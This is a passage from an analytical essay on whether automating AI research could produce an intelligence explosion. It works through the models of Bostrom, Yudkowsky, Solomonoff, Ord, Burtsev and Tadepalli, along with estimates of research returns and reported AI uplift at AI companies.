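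The size of the compounded loss depends on β, which Thorstad does not estimate for AI. Over a thousandfold improvement with a fixed research force, the growth rate falls by a factor of four if β is 0.2 and about two billion if β is 3.1. As Thorstad notes, diminishing productivity limits what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research machines could supply. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automating research can offset diminishing returns.

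Thorstad's use of the chip data against Bostrom is less convincing. He infers from the 18-fold rise in effort that hardware recalcitrance has been increasing. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, while Bloom and colleagues measured the effort per doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, so the number added each year grew about three-million-fold. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. With β at 0.2, recalcitrance falls as 1/I^0.8, only a little more slowly than Bostrom assumed.

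Thorstad can reply that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, which he also argues. If each doubling of transistors adds only one fixed unit of intelligence, effort per unit did rise 18-fold. But then his objection depends entirely on this claim about the scale, and the evidence for it comes largely from measures such as chess ratings, which are logarithmic by construction.

### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

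In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is how much additional intelligence an AI gets from using its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

He starts with the pessimistic case. In many computing problems, each further step in performance takes many times more computation than the last. If w units of work yield only log(w) in improvement, reinvesting the gain achieves almost nothing. For w = 100, the first improvement is 4.605, reinvesting it raises the total to 4.650, and another round raises it to 4.651. If returns were logarithmic like this, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one copy.

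Yudkowsky counters this by repeating his 2008 argument that natural selection did not take ten times as long to make the step to *Homo sapiens* as it took to make the previous step. He calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified" but reaches roughly the same conclusion in a longer analysis.

The argument has some force against the logarithmic case, because progress in evolution, unlike in the chip industry, could not have come from hiring more researchers. But it still needs a way to compare the sizes of the two steps, which was also the difficulty with the 2008 version. If the steps were equal in absolute terms, β was 1, and if they were equal in percentage terms, β was 0. By Bostrom's equation, a machine doing its own research would grow exponentially in the first case and reach infinity in finite time in the second, so we cannot tell from the fossils whether growth would accelerate.

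Some changes may also be hard for natural selection but easy for a designer, and others the reverse. And since only an intelligent species could study the question, we would observe that evolution had produced intelligence even if it usually fails to. Yudkowsky gives each of these problems its own section. Smarter hominids also did not improve natural selection itself, so their history is evidence about how hard it is to improve a brain, but not about how much a better brain speeds up the next improvement.

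He also argues that we would underestimate a machine if we judged it by human history. People reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge, speed up or rewrite. An AI could do all three. This is a good reason not to treat 1 − β, estimated from human research, as the exponent of a machine's whole feedback loop. But it doesn't make β smaller, because the machine would still be looking for the same ideas.

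Yudkowsky expects a capable agent to look for a new line of research when ideas in the current one get harder to find. He writes that a rational agent will try to get around an obstacle, whereas a heap of uranium does not try to push out the rod that slows its reaction. Bloom and colleagues had considered something similar for the economy. Research might get harder within each product while people keep growth going by inventing new products, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors. If switching had been enough, research productivity for the whole economy would have stayed constant, but it fell by a factor of 41. People may be worse at switching than a superintelligent machine would be, but Yudkowsky offers no measurement of how much better the machine would do. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem, and proposes that each side write down its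 return curves and state which historical observations would refute them.

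## Chip designers working on their own chips, and the time each cycle takes

A machine could speed up research even if its ideas were no better than people's, as long as it had them sooner. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, worked out one version of this possibility in 1985, and Yudkowsky used another in the debate with Hanson. In both, artificial researchers run on computers that their own work improves, so each improvement shortens the time to the next.

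### Two years, one year, six months

Suppose the researchers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of chips. On the original chips, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one calendar year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By the end of year 4, the designers have completed infinitely many doublings. *Sustained Strong Recursion* assumes 18 months of work per doubling, which shortens the total to three years.

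The continuous version uses the same assumptions. Let s be the speed of the chips, starting at 1. Each year of work raises s at a rate of ln 2/2, or about 35%, and researchers on chips of speed s do s years of work per calendar year. Multiplying the two gives

ds/dt = (ln 2/2)·s²

The solution is s = 1/(1 − (ln 2/2)·t), which reaches infinity at t = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. That is more than a year earlier than in the series.

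The gap comes from the moment at which the researchers start to benefit from their work. In the series, they spend the whole of the first two years on the original chips, even when the faster ones are almost ready. In the equation, they move to every tiny improvement at once, so the first doubling takes only 1.44 years. Other step sizes give other dates:

| Gain in speed before the researchers change chips | Years until infinity |
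|---|---|
| no minimum (the equation) | 2.9 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| twofold (the series) | 4.0 |
| fourfold | 5.3 |
| thousandfold | 20 |

Larger steps delay the point at which growth becomes infinite but do not remove it, because each step still takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous step took.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let the researchers become more numerous instead of faster. He started from a time when artificial computer scientists match the human ones in total capacity. Let c be the size of the community (1 at the start), x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on new machines. Then

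dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The constant A is ln 2/4, because Solomonoff assumed that a community of size 1 halves the price of computing every four years. A community twice that size halves it in two years. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. With that budget, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of it, this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half. Any positive budget eventually produces this result, and cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

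Most of the growth comes at the end. With the middle budget, the community reaches ten times its original size about a year before the date it becomes infinite, and a hundred times six weeks before. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down somewhere. He thought their critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate, which so far had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely.

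Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, offered the story as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a forecast, and wrote that nothing justified an endless series of 18-month doublings. The 2008 version lists what else would have to run at the speed of the chips, including the robots that handle materials, the sensors, the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories.

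That list matters because delays in working time and calendar time have very different effects. If researchers who run 1,000 times faster than people get stuck for ten years of their own time, less than four calendar days pass. But if a manufacturing step takes one calendar day, they wait almost three years of their own time for it.

### How much would old computers slow Intel down?

Real chip engineers use computers but do not run on them. Some readers of the 2008 debate thought that using computers was enough to make Moore's law recursive. *Sustained Strong Recursion* tests this idea with two questions. How much longer would the next doubling take if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, ten years out of date? How much sooner would it come if they had computers from 2018, in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about their design?

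Yudkowsky, who had never worked at Intel, guessed that the 18-month doubling time would become 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. He thought that salaries and factories limited Intel far more than computing power did. Ten years of 18-month doublings make computers about a hundred times faster, so his guess implies that 1% more computing power speeds up progress by only about 0.012%. For researchers who run on the chips, 1% more computing power speeds up progress by 1%. If they received chips from six doublings ahead, they would make 64 times as much progress per calendar year.

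Yudkowsky invited corrections from anyone at Intel, and a former employee who signed as Jed replied. Jed had spent two years in the part of the company that develops manufacturing processes, and thought that progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. For example, engineers use physical simulation to find the slowest signal paths in a chip, which limit its speed, and better simulation lets them leave a smaller safety margin. A colleague also wrote software that let engineers watch a working chip through an electron microscope, and found the cause of manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. Jed added that a cluster of old machines could not simply replace a fast new one, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and harder to change.

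When pressed for a number, Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But developing smaller transistors requires physical experiments, and much of that work would not go faster. Jed therefore assumed, conservatively, that faster computers would not speed up the development of manufacturing processes. Since manufacturing limits the number of transistors on a chip, Intel would get much more adventurous designs but not more transistors. On that assumption, Yudkowsky was wrong about chip design but roughly right about Moore's law in the strict sense of transistor counts.

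Tim Tyler, another commenter, objected to the test itself. He argued that Intel's chips help the company mostly through people outside it who write its software tools and design its other equipment, so replacing only the computers inside Intel would miss that part of the loop.

### Strong feedback, steady growth

Even if Jed was right about the feedback, growth need not accelerate, because each chip is also harder to design than the last. According to *The Curve of Capability*, each generation of computers helps to design the next, but designing each generation in the same time takes twice the computing power that the previous one did. Jed likewise noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex.

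Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law took an 18-fold rise in research effort, even though the engineers' own computers had improved enormously. This shows that the work got harder faster than better computers made it easier.

The previous section's estimate for chips, a β of 0.2, is therefore the rising difficulty that remains after better tools have offset part of it. Let φ be the percentage by which progress speeds up when the engineers' computers get 1% faster. Without better tools, β would have been about 0.2 + φ. That is 0.21 if φ is 0.012, as Yudkowsky guessed, and 1.2 if Jed's "close to linear" means a φ of 1. The feedback is much stronger in the second case, but in both it falls short of the difficulty by about 0.2, which fits an industry that needed more people every year to keep growing at a steady rate.

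Yudkowsky had suggested a similar explanation to Hanson. He wrote that if computers have little effect on Intel's research, something else must keep Moore's law exponential, and that perhaps the company spends whatever it takes to achieve a certain percentage improvement.

The size of φ also affects the thought experiment. When researchers run on their own chips, they and their tools speed up together. A simulation that used to take an hour still takes an hour as the researchers experience it. Because faster chips no longer give them better tools for each hour of work, the working time per doubling rises with the full difficulty, 0.2 + φ.

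With Yudkowsky's φ, each doubling takes about 16% more work than the one before, and the calendar series becomes 2 + 1.16 + 0.67 + …, which adds up to 4.7 years. With a φ of 1, each doubling takes 2.3 times as much work, but the researchers think only twice as fast, so the series becomes 2 + 2.3 + 2.6 + … and has no finite sum. The dividing line is a φ of 0.8. Jed's assumption about manufacturing suggests that φ for transistor counts is well below 1, but nobody in the exchange had measured it. A stronger case that today's engineers depend on their computers would weaken the case that researchers running on their own chips would reach infinite speed in a finite time.

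### Cycles of fixed length

Ord shows that the infinity in the original series depends on the cycles getting shorter without limit. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, a term biologists and nuclear physicists use in the same way.

Feedback usually comes in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume steps up about ten times a second. These steps are so short that a smooth equation describes the rise well. The steps in AI development can take months or years, and a smooth equation may then be badly wrong.

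Take dy/dt = y², which starts at 1 and reaches infinity at t = 1. Now let the gain arrive only once per unit of time, so that a level of A becomes A + A². The levels are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, …

At t = 1, when the smooth process is already infinite, the stepwise one has just reached 2. By the tenth step, its level has 209 digits. But it is still finite after every step, and would be even under a stronger rule, because if every cycle takes the same time, only finitely many cycles fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

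In smooth equations, y can grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time only if its rate of growth falls in a narrow range around y·log y. When every cycle takes the same amount of time, faster-than-exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

A lower limit on the generation time has almost the same effect as a fixed generation time. Suppose manufacturing adds six calendar months to every cycle of the chip designers, however fast they think. Their cycles then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, approaching six months. In year 4, when the original process reaches infinity, the chips are only four times as fast as at the start. By year 9 they are a thousand times as fast, and from then on their speed doubles about every six months.

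Ord expects a similar pattern if AI takes over AI research. The growth rate would rise from its level under human researchers as the cycles get shorter, settle at some high value once the cycles can't get any shorter, and fall later as the systems approach a ceiling.

### Ord's theorem

Ord then asks exactly how fast the cycles have to shrink. Let the cycles take times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and let each one change the level A by a finite amount. His theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

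- the cycle times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up to infinity.

Suppose both conditions hold, and let t* be the total of all the cycle times. Since the gains add up to infinity, A passes any given level for good after a finite number of cycles, and these take less time than t*. A therefore grows beyond all bounds before t*.

If the first condition fails, the cycle times eventually add up to more than any number of years, so only finitely many cycles finish before any date, and A is finite at that date. If the second condition fails, A never gets past some finite level, no matter how many cycles take place.

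The halving series meets both conditions, since its cycle times add up to 4 years and its gains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have no finite total. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would also be enough, because they have no finite total either. Cycle times that follow this pattern shrink too slowly, because their total isn't finite.

Ord reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec found an early form of the result. Suppose each generation of chips takes two years of work at the first generation's speed. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the total calendar time is 2·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, the total is about 3.3 years. Chip speed therefore doesn't have to grow exponentially for the designers to get through infinitely many generations in a finite time.

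Two of Ord's examples show that large gains cannot make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. In one process, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four cycles, or about two years, but it never becomes infinite. In the other, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process has gained about 2 after two years and about 69 after fifty, but it reaches infinity in year 101.

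Anyone who had to live with one of these processes would worry more about the first. Knowing whether growth is singular is little help in judging how dangerous or fast it is within a human lifetime. We need to know how many cycles fit into that time and how much each one adds.

The theorem also shows why the doubling time, which is easier to observe, can mislead. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, the time per doubling falls towards zero because each step contains more doublings than the last. But the steps never get shorter, so the growth is not singular.

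### What measurements over a limited range can show

Both of Ord's conditions are about the whole infinite sequence of cycles. Any finite number of cycles takes a finite time and yields a finite gain, so those cycles don't determine whether the total time or the total gain over the whole sequence is finite.

Suppose an observer has seen four cycles, of 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. If the halving continues, all the remaining cycles together take three more months, and the process then reaches infinity. But the same record is also consistent with cycles that stay at three months from now on, in which case the process never reaches infinity. A long record of steady cycles doesn't rule out singular growth either, because the cycles could start to shrink next year.

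The same problem affects the elasticity from the first section. A value above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is evidence against it, but Ord considers both kinds of evidence limited, since strong growth at one level can make up for weak growth at another. He recommends also looking at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. How far it can fall is partly an engineering question, so someone who knows which steps in a cycle need a fixed amount of calendar time can set a lower bound on the generation time without waiting for more cycles.

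### Delay and rising difficulty in one equation

Burtsev's model contains both a delay and research that gets harder. Suppose AI capability advances along some path at speed v, and a laboratory gets slightly ahead of that path. Let ξ be the size of this lead. Then

dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vg·ξ(t − τ)

Here σ measures how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. The first term shrinks the lead, because whoever is ahead is working on harder problems. The feedback gain g measures how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, counting only the benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. The delay τ is the time before that benefit arrives, so the second term depends on how large the lead was τ years ago.

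The lead grows if the ratio R = g/σ from the first section is above 1. Burtsev calls R a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics. It is unrelated to Solomonoff's R and plays the same role as m did for self-improving programs. For the chip industry, the corresponding ratio is φ/(0.2 + φ), which is about 0.06 with Yudkowsky's guess and 0.83 with a φ of 1.

The speed v multiplies both terms and cancels out of R, so fast progress does not prove self-amplification. Self-amplification can also be too slow for anyone to notice in a few years of data. If R is 1.05, vσ is 1 per year and the delay is half a year, a lead takes about 21 years to double.

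The delay limits how fast a lead can grow. If ξ grows as e^(λt), the equation becomes

λ + vσ = vg·e^(−λτ)

When research is very fast, or the delay very long, λ is negligible next to vσ. The equation then reduces to e^(λτ) = g/σ = R, so λ = ln R/τ. For R = 2 and a delay of half a year, λ is 0.693/0.5, or about 1.39 per year. Each improvement leads to twice as much improvement one cycle later, so the lead doubles every six months and quadruples every year.

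| Pace of research, vσ (per year) | Growth of a lead in one year, no delay | Growth of a lead in one year, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11-fold | 1.10-fold |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 10 | 22,000-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100 | 10⁴³-fold | 3.9-fold |
| no limit | no limit | 4-fold |

The delay in each cycle hardly matters while research is slow, but once research is fast, making it another ten times faster would achieve almost nothing unless the cycle also got shorter.

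Feedback can still matter when R is below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback shortens the time AI takes to reach his threshold for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. These figures are illustrative, since he chose the strength of the feedback and the rate of hardening himself and notes that no data determine their values.

R can also be below 1 within each laboratory but above 1 across all of them together. Suppose two laboratories copy each other's methods, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.6 more units there and 0.5 at the other. If both start with one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next round. An estimate of R from a single company's records could therefore miss amplification across the industry.

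### How long real cycles take

The available figures for generation times are rough, and Ord gives only orders of magnitude. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months to develop. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Ordinary chip production falls between these extremes, since a chip spends months in the factory and a new factory takes years to build. Burtsev's half-year is an assumption he considers plausible for AI research, not a measurement.

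Chipmaking cycles do not seem to be getting shorter. Jed described design cycles of constant length, and *Innovating at Speed and at Scale* (2022) reports that the time and cost of introducing new semiconductor technologies have increased drastically, partly because devices have become more complex. Ord's first condition requires cycles to get shorter. Decades of faster computers have not shortened them, though human engineers did the work throughout.

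Cycles in AI software have more room to shrink. Ord discusses a possibility from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which each generation of AI makes the next slightly faster to train. If this went on indefinitely, the training times could add up to a finite total, but Ord expects them to level off at some minimum. He also doubts that the loops that take seconds could run away by themselves. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold soon runs out of useful changes if the model inside it stays the same, much like the compilers and coding agents described earlier.

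The longer the cycle, the larger each gain has to be. For AI to improve tenfold a year, a loop with a one-month cycle has to deliver a 21% improvement per cycle, one with a six-month cycle a 3.2-fold improvement, and one with a two-year cycle a hundredfold improvement. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

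## AI systems improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips

Building a chip factory takes years, but a company can switch its existing chips to a better AI model almost at once. In the fastest form of the loop, therefore, AI systems do research that makes AI software more efficient, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the roughly 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours in a test of AI research tasks. It assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no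 more computing power to run than today's systems.

### How automation changes the exponent

Jones's research equation, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β), applies here if A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. Ord, following recent papers by economists, supposes that AI does all the research. Labour is then the number of chips times the work each chip can do, L = C·A. Substituting this gives

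dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

With human researchers, the exponent was 1 − β. Automation adds λ to it, because 1% more efficiency now also supplies 1% more labour, which makes progress λ percent faster. With C fixed, growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β, that is, if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Both processes in the table start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take as the recent pace of software progress. The middle column uses their values for λ and β, averaged over three fields of AI research. The right-hand column is an invented case with a return of 0.7.

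| Doubling of efficiency | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.70, β = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Sixth | 1.2 months | 12.7 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 24 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 9 years |

After nine doublings, the growth rate in the first case is eleven times its initial value, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite less than two months later. In the second case, the growth rate has fallen to less than a sixth of its initial value, although efficiency is still rising.

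A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should keep the gain below twofold. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same return lowers β to 0.72. Growth still accelerates, but a tenfold rise in the growth rate takes 23 months instead of 17.

Ord calls the process an efficiency explosion because the equation increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to that case by assuming that a more capable model is worth proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

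### Estimates of the return to research

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For AI software, neither rate is well known. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. Training efficiency improves when reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power. The last column of the table shows the return each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

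| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The threefold yearly growth in research effort is a rough figure. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and computing power about threefold. If research effort had only doubled each year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would imply a return of 1.6.

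According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and by Eth and Davidson for Forethought (2025) indicate that software progress would not accelerate without additional feedback loops, such as the one through AI labour. In Jones's equation, this means that β is positive, but λ may or may not be larger than β.

Later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, give central values from 1.2 to 1.9 for the return in three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues quote the 90% credible intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include returns well below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the whole debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

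One weakness is the measure of research effort, which is the number of different people who published papers in a field. Depending on how narrowly the field is defined, this count can leave out people whose work contributed to it or include people whose work did not. Either error distorts the estimated return to research effort if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

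The estimates also come from a period when computing power grew rapidly, so they may be too high for a company whose stock of chips is fixed. Some software improvements help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains at high levels of computing power but relatively small ones at low levels. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which further progress requires more chips.

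Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out later training and the programs that give models tools. Counting researchers also undervalues gains in ability if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, but the effect of growing computing power is the most relevant when the stock of chips is fixed.

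### Adding up the paths

Full automation is a limiting case. At present, people and AI systems share the research, and an improvement may pass through several steps before it speeds up the next one. Cunningham and colleagues draw an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects and give each arrow an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each path to get its strength, then add the strengths of all paths that lead from efficiency back to the speed of progress. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this sum is above 1.

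Jones's equation with AI labour has two such paths. The direct path, from existing technology to the speed of further progress, has an elasticity of 1 − β. The other runs through labour and has an elasticity of 1 × λ, because labour rises in proportion to efficiency. Their sum is 1 + λ − β, the exponent derived above.

Suppose AI does only part of the research. The direct path has a strength of 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.25%. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.9, so the growth rate falls. If better agents raise the effect of capability on research speed from 0.25% to 0.35%, the total becomes 1.1 and the growth rate starts to rise, even though people still do some of the work. The total can fall back below 1 later if the work that only people can do starts to slow the rest.

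### What one index point has to be worth

To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues subtract the direct path and rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × x × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. x is the extra research effort that one more point on the index brings. The index has risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition becomes

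1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x has to exceed about 0.15. One index point takes about 15% more efficiency, and with a return of 1, a lasting 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort. The loop sustains its own acceleration if a model that scores one point higher supplies at least that much. (These are continuously compounded percentages.) Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

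The estimate of the actual gain per point comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift.

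Each of these numbers could be wrong by enough to matter:

- **The return of 1.** If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as the highest estimate has it, the return is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the 9% already observed. If it improves 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%. Research effort may also be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the return.
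- **The 6.5 points.** This figure comes from differences in training compute. If better algorithms do less than extra compute when the number of chips is fixed, it is too high. At 5 points, the threshold would be 20%.
- **The fourfold uplift.** Staff probably overestimated it, and it measures their productivity, while research also depends on chips for experiments. The survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the lead of Opus 4.8.
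- **The average over 16 points.** Suppose the first ten points brought a 1.5-fold gain and the last six the rest of the fourfold gain. The last six would then have been worth 16% each, just above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate x that avoids surveys. Older data on how much extra computing at run time can replace extra training imply that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. Multiplying this percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives x. At 30%, companies would have to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold, while at 15% even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No public data show this share.

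Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. In a separate note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That reading is fair because, although the estimate of 9% is below 15%, the highest published figure for efficiency gains would reverse the result.

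### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs AI systems that are good at improving AI software, whether or not they are good at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which feeds back into AI research, from broad capability, which affects the wider economy.

Narrow capability could accelerate without broad capability doing the same. Suppose the feedback has a strength of 1.2, so algorithms improve at a rising rate, but each 1% gain in efficiency also weakens the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.3%. Broad capability accelerates only if the first number minus the second exceeds 1. Here the difference is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so it does not accelerate.

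Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because software can improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, games and much of mathematics. But narrow progress could spread to other tasks. For example, a system that only optimises benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

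A test by Epoch AI shows that the two kinds of capability can be far apart. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the 15% threshold, since a point on the index may be a poor measure of a model's usefulness in research.

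### More AI researchers or better ones

In the equation L = C·A, AI researchers are interchangeable units of labour. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks. All of them are needed, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

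Neither kind of progress is enough by itself. If AI can do half the tasks, people must still do the other half, so with Tadepalli's values even unlimited computing power raises research output only about sixfold. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI learns to do every task but its efficiency stays the same, the chips still supply a fixed amount of labour, spread over more tasks. If that amount equals the labour of the human staff, research output can at most double.

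This gives two returns to research, one for efficiency and one for capability. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by the remaining human tasks doubles. Growth accelerates in the long run only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one determines how fast. If AI labour grows in proportion to A, the efficiency condition is the usual λ/β > 1.

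| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Return for capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Tadepalli then drew random values for each input to reflect its uncertainty, and growth accelerated in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Growth accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% is sensitive to the choice of inputs because the central estimate for efficiency lies almost exactly on the threshold. Better data on efficiency would do more to settle whether growth accelerates than better data on all the other inputs combined.

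The capability estimate depends on a longer chain of assumptions. Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon with an assumed distribution of task lengths in research. The model also assumes that progress continues to extend automation at the same proportional rate, and it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. Tadepalli asks whether growth would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for that. Their answers, "about even odds" and "not yet", are therefore compatible.

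### What AI companies report

All these calculations depend on how much AI already adds to research. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

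Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. If coding took half of their time before AI, and nothing else got faster, a standard economic model gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. This estimate depends little on how well extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so an eightfold increase must mean that AI has made coding far faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same increase.

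Kwa mainly worries that AI writes more code than people would for the same purpose, or writes code that is barely useful. Adjusting for wordiness using early-2025 data lowers his estimate to around 2, and his central guess is 2.5.

Overall progress speeds up less than researchers' output does, because experiments also need chips. Under one rule that Kwa quotes, a 2.5-fold gain in researchers' output makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires a gain of about 3.5-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the gain needed for a doubling nearer 5-fold. Anthropic has said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes, which Redwood Research finds hard to believe. Anyone using these productivity gains to judge the loop has to choose between very different rates for converting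 them into overall progress.

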